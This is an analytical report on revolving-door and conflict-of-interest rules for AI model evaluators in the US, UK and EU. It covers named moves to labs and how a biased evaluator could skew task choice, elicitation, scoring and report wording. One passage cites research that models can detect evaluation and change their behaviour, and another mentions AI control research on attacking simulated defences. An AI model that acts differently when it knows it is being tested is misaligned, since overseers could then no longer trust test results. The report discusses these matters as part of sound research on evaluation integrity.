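An American evaluator can resign and start work at a lab immediately, without asking permission. British and EU evaluators usually have to first tell the public body that employed them, which can attach conditions or object to the move. The American rules are strictest while the evaluator is still in government and talking to the lab about a job.

### Job talks while still in post

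A US evaluator seeking a job at a lab must stop doing official work that affects the lab's finances. The rule is based on the assumption that the hope of a job could sway an official, and researchers have tested this assumption at other regulators.

The duty to withdraw starts earlier than many people would expect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2635.603 Definitions*, officials are seeking employment once they send an employer a CV, start negotiating, or respond to an approach with anything but a rejection. In one example, a defence auditor is visiting a contractor when its head of accounting mentions a possible vacancy and asks whether the auditor might be interested. The auditor asks what the work would involve, and now counts as seeking employment. An evaluator who gave a lab the same reply during a call about test results would have to withdraw from the test.

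A profile on a networking site does not count as seeking a job, and neither does a recruiter's message that the official ignores. An unsolicited CV counts for two months if the employer shows no interest. An evaluator who sent one to a lab on 1 March and heard nothing could go back to testing its models in May.

Polite replies are harder to classify. An official who says they are happy in their job but will remember the offer has rejected it. An official who says they can't discuss a job until their current project ends, but would like to talk then, has begun seeking employment. Either reply could leave the lab and the evaluator with the same understanding, so a careful evaluator could keep the prospect of a job open by giving the first, and continue testing the lab's models.

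This recusal is wider than the one for a past job, because it covers general matters as well as party matters. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a Food and Drug Administration employee who is drafting a regulation on drug research has to stop after beginning to discuss a job with a pharmaceutical company. By the same reasoning, an evaluator discussing a job with OpenAI could not help write a testing method for all frontier developers if it would directly and predictably affect OpenAI's finances. The evaluator might also have to stay out of tests of OpenAI's close rivals. Someone who applied to three leading labs would have little left to do at CAISI, and the agency could let them take leave while they looked for a job.

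The rule makes one allowance. Officials who have only sent an unsolicited CV may keep working on general matters until the employer shows interest.

Once an evaluator and a lab are negotiating, section 208 makes it a crime for the evaluator to work on the lab's test without a written waiver. Negotiations can begin before anyone mentions salary. The auditor in the example is negotiating once the auditor and the prospective employer meet to discuss the duties of the post and the auditor's qualifications. Before negotiations begin, an agency official can authorise the work in writing, using the same factors as for a former employer.

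The agency can also extend the recusal after the talks fail. In the regulation's example, a Securities and Exchange Commission employee sought a partnership at a law firm and didn't get it. The agency may still keep the employee off an investigation of that firm's client, because outsiders could doubt the employee's impartiality. Similarly, being turned down by a lab could bias an evaluator as much as the prospect of a job there.

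A lab researcher who comes to CAISI on leave, with a promise of the old job back, faces tighter restrictions than one who resigned. In the regulation's example, an accountant joins a banking regulator for two years while a corporation keeps a job open. Because this is an arrangement for future employment, the accountant must spend both years staying out of every particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the corporation's finances. The one-year limit on the impartiality rule doesn't shorten this restriction, which comes from the future job.

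These duties are hard to police. Most officials don't have to tell anyone they are job-hunting unless they need to arrange a recusal. Officials who file public financial disclosure forms, most of them senior, must notify an ethics official in writing within three business days of starting negotiations. But the ethics official has no duty under these rules to tell the person's supervisor. If a junior evaluator kept quiet and carried on testing, colleagues might suspect nothing until the lab announced the hire.

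British evaluators have no equivalent point at which they must withdraw. One aim of the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* is to prevent concern that the hope of a job has influenced an official's work, but the rules mostly deal with the new job. Officials who need approval must get it before they accept or announce an offer, and someone in their management chain normally countersigns the form. AISI should therefore learn about a move before it happens, though possibly only after weeks of talks. The manager then decides whether the person should leave a test, using the same guidance on outside interests that covers shares.

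If an EU official is testing a lab's model, a job offer from that lab would surely count as a personal interest under Article 11a of the Staff Regulations. A casual question about vacancies might not, and the article does not define when job talks begin.

### What US law restricts after departure

Section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011) doesn't stop former officials from working for a lab, but it restricts what they may say to the government on someone else's behalf. Its three main prohibitions cover contacts that a former official makes to influence the government.

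| Length | Former officials covered | Contacts barred |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a party matter | With any federal agency or court about that matter |
| Two years | Anyone responsible for a party matter that was pending in their last year of service | With any federal agency or court about that matter |
| One year | Senior employees | With their former agency about any matter on which they seek official action |

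The two-year bar covers a team leader even for tests that the team was running but the leader did not work on. The one-year bar depends mostly on pay. The cut-off is 86.5% of the rate for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal officials. That was about $191,900 in 2024, so the bar could cover a well-paid scientist who manages nobody. The penalties are the same as for section 208.

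Suppose Ruth Ames leaves CAISSI in June 2030 for a lab whose model she tested that spring. From her first day, she may help her new colleagues fix the weaknesses that CAISSI reported to them and advise them on how to answer its report. But she may never call her old team on the lab's behalf to argue that the report was too harsh.

Ames's advice has to stay behind the scenes. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a former official writes a report that a client will give to her old agency. The report counts as a communication from her, even though she doesn't sign it, because it carries her firm's name and she expects the agency to know who wrote it. Ames could likewise break the law if she drafted the lab's reply and her old colleagues would recognise it as hers, even if someone else sent it.

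An exception covers people who contact the government only to provide scientific or technological information, under procedures that the agency accepts. It could matter a lot in AI testing, because most contact between a lab and CAISI is technical. A former evaluator could probably use it to explain how a safeguard works, but could not use it to argue that CAISI should withdraw a finding.

The rule is less clear when the lab releases a new model. The permanent bar covers the particular matter that the official worked on, and a test of next year's model may be a separate matter. If both tests fall under one agreement that Ames helped negotiate, an ethics official could treat them as the same matter. With several model releases a year, that decision could determine whether the bar restricts an evaluator for a few months or for much longer.

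The US Procurement Integrity Act bars certain former officials from accepting pay from a contractor for one year if they held particular roles or made particular decisions on a contract worth more than $10 million, a threshold confirmed in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*. CAISI's annual budget was about $10 million, so few of its evaluators are likely to have worked on such a contract, but a Pentagon official who chose a lab for a large contract could easily fall under the ban.

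President Biden's ethics pledge went further for political appointees. According to the Office of Government Ethics, it barred senior appointees for a year from materially helping others make contacts that the appointees could not make themselves. That would have stopped a former director from coaching a lab's lobbyists. The pledge is no longer in force, and section 207 allows this kind of help.

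### Elizabeth Kelly and Paul Christiano

Elizabeth Kelly is the clearest American case of an evaluator leaving for a lab. She became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left after a year and then joined Anthropic, where she is head of beneficial deployments (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*).

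Kelly was an evaluator in the broad sense, because she directed the body that ran the tests. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her duties as leadership, management and oversight, so she probably did not run tests herself. If she worked substantially on the Anthropic agreement, section 207 permanently bars her from trying to influence the government about it on the company's behalf. The two-year bar on other party matters that were under her responsibility lasts until February 2027, and any one-year bar ended in February 2026. None of these bars would have delayed her start at Anthropic.

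There is no evidence that she favoured Anthropic or broke any rule. But there appears to be no public record of when she began talking to the company or of any recusal that followed, so outsiders cannot check whether the job talks overlapped with her work on its models.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. His job at CAISI was to design and run model tests, so he is an evaluator in the strict sense. The appointment brings him back to his former lab.

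Even an unpaid directorship counts as employment under the US job-seeking rules. Christiano would have had to stay out of tests of OpenAI's models from the moment he gave the foundation any answer except a rejection, unless he had written permission. If he took the seat while still in government, section 208 would treat the foundation's financial interests as his own. If he left first, section 207 would limit his contacts with his old colleagues. His new role overseeing safety may be a good use of what he knows, but it makes the dates of the talks and of any recusal more important.

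### How the British rules work

The British rules depend on grade. Permanent secretaries and directors general, the two highest grades, must apply before taking any new job within two years of leaving. Permanent secretaries also normally wait at least three months. The rules cover other senior civil servants for two years and everyone below them for one year, which a department can extend to two in exceptional cases.

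Below the top two grades, people have to apply only if their work meets one of seven conditions. Two of these would cover most evaluators who want to join a lab: any official dealings with the new employer in the past two years, and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A researcher who had tested only Anthropic's models would probably have to apply before joining OpenAI, because she would have seen a competitor's secrets during the tests.

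The department decides these cases. It can approve the job, impose a waiting period, ban lobbying, or keep the person away from part of the new employer's business. No condition can last more than two years from the last day of paid service. A department could let a former evaluator work on a lab's interpretability research but bar them for a year from preparing its models for AISI's tests.

A waiting period can be expensive. The department should first try to find the person other work, and can consider paying them if there is none. For a researcher on £135,000, the top of the range in AISI's broad research advert, three months' salary would be £33,750.

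In its accompanying guidance, which is stricter in places, the Cabinet Office expects people not to work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, with some exceptions. AISI has no regulatory powers, so its staff could argue that the expectation doesn't apply to them. Departments can also find a job unsuitable if no condition or delay would deal with the risk from commercially sensitive information the person has seen.

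But the guidance treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor. An evaluator who came from a lab would therefore find it easier to return to one than a career civil servant would to join one. This makes some sense, since the lab would mostly be hiring skills the person had before entering government, but it doesn't address what the evaluator has since learned about rival labs.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until it closed on 13 October 2025. ACOBA (2025) announced that former ministers would instead apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the most senior officials to the Civil Service Commission. The commission advises the prime minister, who makes the final decision in most cases. In *Advising on exits*, Stuart (2025), who heads the commission, explained its new role. Departments still handle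 the great majority of applications, so the decision-maker has not changed for most AISI researchers.

The main change for evaluators, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*, is that the government asked the commission to audit departments' decisions regularly. An audit could show whether AISI's applications get the same scrutiny as those from other teams. ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that restructuring alone was not enough. Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba* reported that her committee handled a record number of cases in 2024–25, more than 370, after more than 100 ministers left government following the election.

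Enforcement is weak. The commission publishes breaches in the cases it handles, but the rules set no fine or other penalty. Departments publish summaries of their advice for senior civil servants but nothing for lower grades. They also tell the new employer about any conditions. This may be more effective than the threat of publicity, because a lab that wants to keep working with AISI has a reason to respect the conditions.

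### Researchers who left AISI

At least two AISI researchers below the top posts have moved to OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who had also worked at Anthropic, worked on AI control (keeping a model in check even if it tries to misbehave) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). He now monitors AI agents at OpenAI for signs of misalignment, according to his page at MATS, a research training programme. Ollie Matthews moved from AISI's control team to OpenAI's alignment team, also according to MATS.

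It isn't clear that either man was an evaluator in the strict sense. Much of AISI's control research involved simulating defences and then attacking them, and the two profiles don't mention tests of a particular lab's model. Even so, both men may have needed approval, since any official dealings with OpenAI would have been enough to require it. The department would have published its decision only if they held senior grades.

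Some evaluators leave for work outside the labs. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit research organisation. He planned to stay on as an adviser. He also wrote that he had once underrated research outside labs, partly because of his "AI lab blinders".

Nobody appears to publish a count of evaluators who have joined labs, in any of the three systems. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) covers a much wider group, so even its complete tally would not give a rate for evaluators. A useful figure would also need the number who left for universities, non-profits or other government jobs.

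### Rishi Sunak and Matt Clifford

Neither of the two best-documented British moves involved an evaluator. Rishi Sunak launched AISI's predecessor as prime minister. In September 2025, ACOBA approved his part-time job as a senior adviser to Anthropic, under conditions set out in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

ACOBA found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic once, at a round table in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about the company specifically. He had also been out of office for 14 months, during which AI had changed a lot. Most of these points would not apply to an evaluator who leaves straight after a test.

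ACOBA told Sunak never to use privileged information from his time in office. Four other conditions ran for two years from his last day as a minister:

- no lobbying of the UK government for Anthropic
- no advice on bids or contracts connected with the government's work
- no work beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics that didn't conflict with his time in office
- no starting contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf

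Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing. But the two years began when Sunak left office in July 2024, so these four restrictions ended in July 2026, about ten months after the letter. An official who waits before joining a lab therefore works there under restrictions for less time.

In September 2026, Matt Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs and planned to keep a public role as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. He had helped to create the taskforce that became AISI, but he was not an evaluator. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI until the end of July 2025, when Jade Leung replaced him.

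ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the responsible department had reviewed the overlap and agreed that Clifford would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said he had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the overlap a clear conflict of interest in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's letter to the AI minister. She asked to see the department's assessment, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford announced his resignation five days after joining Anthropic, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Nobody has alleged that he acted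 improperly.

Onwurah's second question also matters for AISI. Recusal works when an official has to give up only a small part of the job. It is difficult for a chair, who has to oversee the whole organisation, and would be difficult in much the same way for a head of testing at AISI who had accepted a job at a leading lab.

### Leaving the AI Office

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires former EU officials to tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, as the European Commission's *Publication of information concerning occupational activities of senior officials* (2022) explains. This includes unpaid work. The duty also applies by analogy to temporary and contract staff, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *Information regarding occupational activities of former senior officials* (2025), so it covers technical specialists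 on short contracts.

The Commission can forbid a job or impose conditions on it if the job relates to the person's work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. An evaluator who tested a lab's model and then wanted to prepare the lab's defence against an AI Office investigation would meet both criteria. The Commission has 30 working days to decide, and if it doesn't reply in that time, the person may take the job.

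The Commission's power to forbid a move is stronger than anything in section 207, but the European Ombudsman notes that work is a fundamental right, so any restriction has to be necessary and proportionate. A two-year ban on working for any AI company would be hard to defend for a junior tester who had seen one lab's model. A shorter ban on work connected with that model would be much easier to justify. The Ombudsman also wants closer scrutiny of senior officials, and points out that the Commission's growing use of contract staff makes its workforce more mobile.

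For 12 months after senior officials leave, the Commission should in principle also bar them from lobbying its staff on matters they handled in their last three years of service. Institutions also publish information about these officials' new jobs. The European Ombudsman's *Publication of information on former senior staff* (2019) treats this as a way to help enforce the ban. Most evaluators are too junior for either rule to apply.

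Campaigners doubt that the Commission applies Article 16 seriously. Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), which predates the AI Office, argued that the Commission had treated the rules as a formality when officials left for lobbying work. Some of those officials came from DG CNECT, the department that now houses the office. No case of an AI Office evaluator joining a lab appears to be public, so there is little evidence of how the Commission would treat one.

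Article 16 does not cover the outside experts on the scientific panel, because they are not EU staff. A member who resigned to join a lab would not need the Commission's permission.

### What a departing evaluator may not reveal

Confidentiality duties last longer than most limits on jobs and lobbying. British officials may use the skills and experience they gained in government but may never use or disclose privileged information, which ACOBA defined as official information that is not public. The Official Secrets Act may also apply. In the EU, Article 17 of the Staff Regulations still bars officials from unauthorised disclosure after they leave. The Ombudsman's office reminds its own departing staff of this duty in writing at least a month before they go.

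In the United States, the main criminal statute against officials disclosing companies' trade secrets, section 1905 of title 18, is written for serving officials. A former evaluator who gave a new employer a rival's secrets could still face a lawsuit or prosecution under general trade secret law, and separate laws protect classified information.

All of these rules are difficult to apply to what an evaluator remembers. An evaluator who joins a lab may know from professional experience that a certain kind of attack often defeats safeguards, and also have confidential knowledge that it defeated a rival's unreleased model last month. If the evaluator suggests trying that attack first, they may not be able to separate the two, and the rival would have trouble proving where the idea came from. A waiting period of a few months would help more here than a lobbying ban, because the rival could release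 the model or fix the flaw in that time.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job talks while in post | Evaluator must withdraw from matters affecting the lab's finances unless authorised | Manager decides how to handle the conflict | Evaluator must report a personal interest that could impair independence |
| Permission to join a lab | Not normally needed | Needed at the top two grades, and below them if the person's work meets one of seven conditions | Evaluator must give notice, and the Commission can forbid the job or restrict it |
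| How long the job rules last | One year, for some officials who worked on large contracts | Two years for senior civil servants, normally one year for others | Two years |
| Waiting period | None in most cases | Normally at least three months for permanent secretaries, case by case for others | Case by case |
| Limits on contacting government | Permanent, two-year and one-year bars | Lobbying ban of up to two years | 12-month lobbying ban, in principle, for senior officials |
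| What becomes public | No routine publication of advice | Advice to senior civil servants | Information on senior officials' new jobs |
| Consequence of a breach | Up to a year in prison, or five for a wilful breach of section 207 | Publication of breaches in the most senior cases | Disciplinary action, even after departure |

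## Where in a model evaluation could a conflict change the result?

A conflict of interest could change the result at almost every stage. Evaluators choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, set a pass mark, interpret unclear results, word the report and agree with the lab on what to publish. A former lab employee could favor one outcome at each of these points without falsifying anything. Nobody appears to have shown that this has happened in a published government evaluation, but outsiders have little of the information they would need to detect it.

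Suppose Ruth Ames leads CAISSI's test of her old lab's newest model in February 2029. She sold her shares in 2027 and her two-year recusal has just ended, so American conflict rules no longer keep her off the work. Her team will set the model 40 tasks to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks without human help. If it completes at least half, CAISSI will advise the lab to strengthen its safeguards. Ames may be tempted to make the model look safer than it is if she still feels loyal to the lab, or more dangerous if she left after a quarrel.

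### Choosing the tests

In Ames's plan, 20 of the tasks involve breaking into websites, and the model completes 14 of them (70%) on its first attempt. The other 20 involve industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, and it completes 4 of those (20%). In total, it completes 18 of the 40 tasks, just under half.

A different mix of tasks would change the verdict. The expected score is 22 with 28 website tasks and 12 industrial ones, but 14 with those numbers reversed. Ames could defend either mix, since attacks on websites are more common and attacks on power stations do more harm. She may also remember what her old lab's models are bad at, and so could guess how her choice would affect the score before running any tasks.

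An institute's official priorities leave most of the choice of tasks open. A team that has to test for cyberattacks must still pick a few dozen tasks from a huge number of possible ones. France's public evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with limited time and computing power first work out which results would matter to a decision, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. If Ames had to write down that reasoning before the test, it would be harder for her to pick tasks for their effect on the score.

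The best check is a dated plan that sets the same tasks for every lab before the team gets access to the model. Someone outside the team could also choose the tasks. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. If the evaluators didn't see the questions in advance either, they could not select any that suited a former employer. A rigid plan might stop a team from following up a danger it notices halfway through, so evaluators should be free to add tests if they label them as additions.

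### Drawing out what the model can do

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities. They can give the model better software tools, clearer instructions, more computing time or more attempts. If a model has a chance p of completing a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A second attempt therefore raises the model's success rate from 70% to 91% on website tasks and from 20% to 36% on industrial ones. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that Ames should expect the model to complete.

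| Mix of tasks | One attempt each | Two attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 website, 28 industrial | 14 | 21 |
| 20 website, 20 industrial | 18 | 25 |
| 28 website, 12 industrial | 22 | 30 |

In practice a model often fails twice for the same reason, so a second attempt would probably help less than this.

An evaluator who is friendly to a lab might stop after one attempt to elicit a dangerous ability from its model, while a hostile one might keep trying for weeks. Stopping too early is usually the worse mistake because a dangerous ability can go undiscovered. If extra effort reveals one, the ability is real, even if the comparison with other labs' models is unfair.

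CAISI could fix the number of attempts and working hours in advance, then invite a second team to try for a higher score. Using one procedure for several labs would also help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, followed the same process with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Setting the pass mark

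Half of the tasks is an arbitrary choice. Ames could argue for 24, because professional hackers complete that many, or for 12, because a good student does.

She also has to decide how to account for chance in the score. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of all the attacks that matter, a score of 18, or 45%, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. A friendly evaluator might advise new safeguards only if the rate is clearly above 50%, while a hostile one might advise them unless the rate is clearly below 50%. Both could call their rule good statistical practice, but with this score only the hostile evaluator would advise new safeguards.

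Ames can't adjust the pass mark or the rule for handling uncertainty to fit the score if both are set beforehand by someone who won't run the test.

### Interpreting unclear results

Suppose the test produces 18 clear successes, 18 clear failures and 4 results that are hard to classify. In two of these, the model got in with a password that the test's designers had left in a file by mistake. In the other two, the network crashed just before the end. The score is 45% if Ames counts all four as failures, 50% (18 of 36) if she leaves them out, and 55% if she counts them as successes.

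Anthropic faced a similar choice in a February 2026 risk report, which cited a staff survey to support the company's view that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also considered the sample too small. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of other evidence, but judged that Anthropic's report did not establish this. There is no sign that the miscount was deliberate, and an outside reviewer, not Anthropic, pointed it out publicly.

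A model's good behaviour can be ambiguous too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. If Ames's model refuses to attack a website, a friendly evaluator may credit the safeguards, while a hostile one may conclude that the model recognised the test.

A second person could score the unclear results without knowing which lab's model produced them, although the model's style might reveal the lab. Evaluators can also publish results from several reasonable methods, so readers can see how much the headline figure depends on the analyst's choice of method. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving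 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Wording the report

The model completed 18 of 40 tasks. Ames could accurately write that it completed "fewer than half" or "nearly half", but the two phrases leave different impressions.

Anthropic faced the same choice in August 2026, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A government institute could avoid some of this by agreeing on standard phrases for each range of scores before the test, and by always printing the score and its margin of error beside the phrase.

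### Letting the lab edit the report

Labs have good reasons to read a draft, since they can correct mistakes, protect trade secrets and spot details that would help an attacker. But an evaluator who is friendly to the lab might accept a change of emphasis as a correction, and a hostile one might reject a valid correction. Suppose Ames's old lab asks her, on security grounds, to delete the success rates for each type of task. If she agreed, readers would see the overall score of 45% but wouldn't learn that the model can break into most of the websites it attacks.

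METR has reviewed Anthropic's work under different terms. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

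The best protection against undisclosed edits is to publish the original and updated texts with an appendix on the differences, as METR did with its review of the February risk report. Governments cannot always do this for tests that involve weapons or cyberattacks, but they could at least list the changes a lab asked for and say which ones they made. Some already favour more openness about methods. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what a test is for, so that readers can judge whether its design, measures and data suit that purpose. The institute would still withhold dangerous material, such as biological test questions.

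### Would a second country notice?

The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Joint testing is a good check on one person's loyalty or grudge, as long as each team scores the results separately before they compare scores. If Ames had dropped the four unclear results and a British team had counted them as successes, the two teams would have had to discuss why.

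A second team's evaluation is a weaker check if both teams use the same tasks, since they would share any bias in the choice of tasks. Britain and the United States also recruit from the same few labs. A third institute with no former employees of the lab being tested could rescore the results. Evaluators could find one through NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU.

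### Has anyone found bias in a government evaluation?

No public study appears to show that a government evaluation favoured or punished an evaluator's former employer. But nobody appears to have done the research that could reveal such a bias, so the lack of findings is only weak evidence that the evaluations are fair. A researcher would need to know who made the main decisions in each test, where those people had worked, and how a team without the same ties scored the same model.

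Random variation in scores would also hide a modest bias. Suppose that former employees' choices lowered their old labs' scores by 5 percentage points on average. Two teams testing the same models, each with 40 tasks of its own, would need to cover about 40 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Governments have published far fewer joint tests than that, and CAISI seems to have stopped publishing its assessments of American models.

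Readers can learn little about evaluators' conflicts of interest from the published reports. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 appeared under the institutes' names rather than those of individual evaluators, and neither institute appears to have a policy of listing evaluators' past employers with its results. When a report names its authors, as with the three METR staff who signed the October review, readers can look up their careers, but they can't tell from the names whether an author owned shares in a lab or was discussing a job with one.

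### AEF-1 and the evaluator who was discussing a job

Some private evaluators have gone further than governments by publishing a common standard on independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, released the standard, called AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, and METR (2025) reported that METR staff contributed to the standard.

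Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to a particular evaluation. They also state on a checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the system's provider or a direct competitor.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the forum, objected to that word in December 2026. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer "no" after leaving the lab the week before, finishing a consultancy for it or receiving a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

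Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but answered "no" to the question about employment. The answer was correct only because the question does not cover job talks, which is a flaw in the question. Bak-Coleman also cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist omits his recent job at OpenAI. Neither example is evidence that anyone skewed a result.

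METR let the evaluator take part and told its readers about the job talks. Under the American job-seeking rules, a CAISI employee in the same position would normally have had to withdraw, but the public might never have found out.

It is hard to say which way the job talks might have pushed the evaluator, because it is unclear which answer Anthropic preferred. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety staff may have disliked that finding, but its investors may have welcomed it, since METR published it two weeks before the company listed on the stock market.

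AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers past jobs and pending offers, and METR's disclosure is some evidence that the duty works. But people who fill in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it. The forum could fix this by adding a question about jobs, consultancies and offers in the past few years.

METR's own conflict policy sets a better test. Staff should imagine publishing every potential conflict in full, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). This is close to the American impartiality rule. By that standard, METR could more easily justify keeping the job-seeker on to tidy data than to help decide the headline estimate.

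Transluce's rules have a similar gap, because they set no waiting period after a job at a lab. At a minimum, its *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. It also requires staff to report other potential conflicts. Transluce is unusually open about its funding. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations.

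### When the institution depends on the lab

Donations like these are a different kind of problem from Ames's loyalty to her old colleagues. One can tell them apart by imagining the evaluator replaced with someone who has never worked at a lab, owns no shares in one and wants no job there. If the pressure disappears, the conflict was personal, and recusal or divestment might have dealt with it. Otherwise, the pressure comes from the institution's position.

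*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published in September 2026 by the blogger SE Gyges, criticises METR's social ties to lab employees and argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR had already acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It could keep those staff off particular assessments, but most of the pressure on METR would remain because Anthropic could still withdraw its access.

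Labs strongly influence evaluations even when nobody has a personal conflict. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), labs largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. They have also reportedly given evaluators very little time, which limits how well any team can elicit a model's capabilities.

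Labs and private evaluators have both proposed limits on financial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out any payment that depends on the findings. METR took no money for its November assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

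Government evaluators already have public funding, but that doesn't guarantee access to new models, as AISI's 17 days without them showed. If a lifelong academic replaced Ames, CAISSI would still need Ames's old lab to hand over its next model, so it would still have a reason to write "fewer than half".

The EU can avoid much of this because it has a legal right to test models. Under draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April, the Commission could demand, among other things, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that a lab gives its own employees. An AI Office evaluator could then write a harsh report without losing access to the next model. But METR states on its website that it gives the office technical help, so some of the office's advice comes from an organisation that still needs the labs' permission to do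 its work.

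## What does research on other regulators show about the revolving door?

Studies of patent examiners and credit rating analysts show that some people favour the firm that is about to hire them. But officials who later take industry jobs are not generally more lenient than their colleagues, and some are stricter. Researchers have paid less attention to people who arrive from industry, as many AI evaluators do. The most relevant study found that such people miss more errors when their old firm is involved.

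### Four ideas about how it works

| Idea | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Officials do favours for firms that may hire them | Softer decisions for the future employer, especially shortly before the move |
| Officials try to impress employers with their skill | Tougher or more accurate work by people who later get good industry jobs |
| Former insiders know where to look | More problems found at the old firm |
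| Former insiders share the industry's outlook | Fewer problems found at the old firm, even with no money at stake |

An official can do a firm a favour in return for a job, which economists call a quid pro quo, without the two sides ever agreeing to it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials and firms can rely on past behaviour and industry norms instead. This leaves no evidence for an investigator to find. An evaluator could soften a report on a lab in the hope of a job there without ever discussing one.

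Officials' wish to show skill can also distort their work. Zheng proposes in *The revolving door* that officials may try to expand the market for their own expertise. An evaluator could do this by designing test procedures so complicated that labs need former evaluators to explain them.

The same person can have several of these motives. An evaluator might work hard on most tests to impress labs in general, but go easy on the one lab they hope to join. A study that averaged their whole record would miss that leniency.

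### Patent examiners and their future employers

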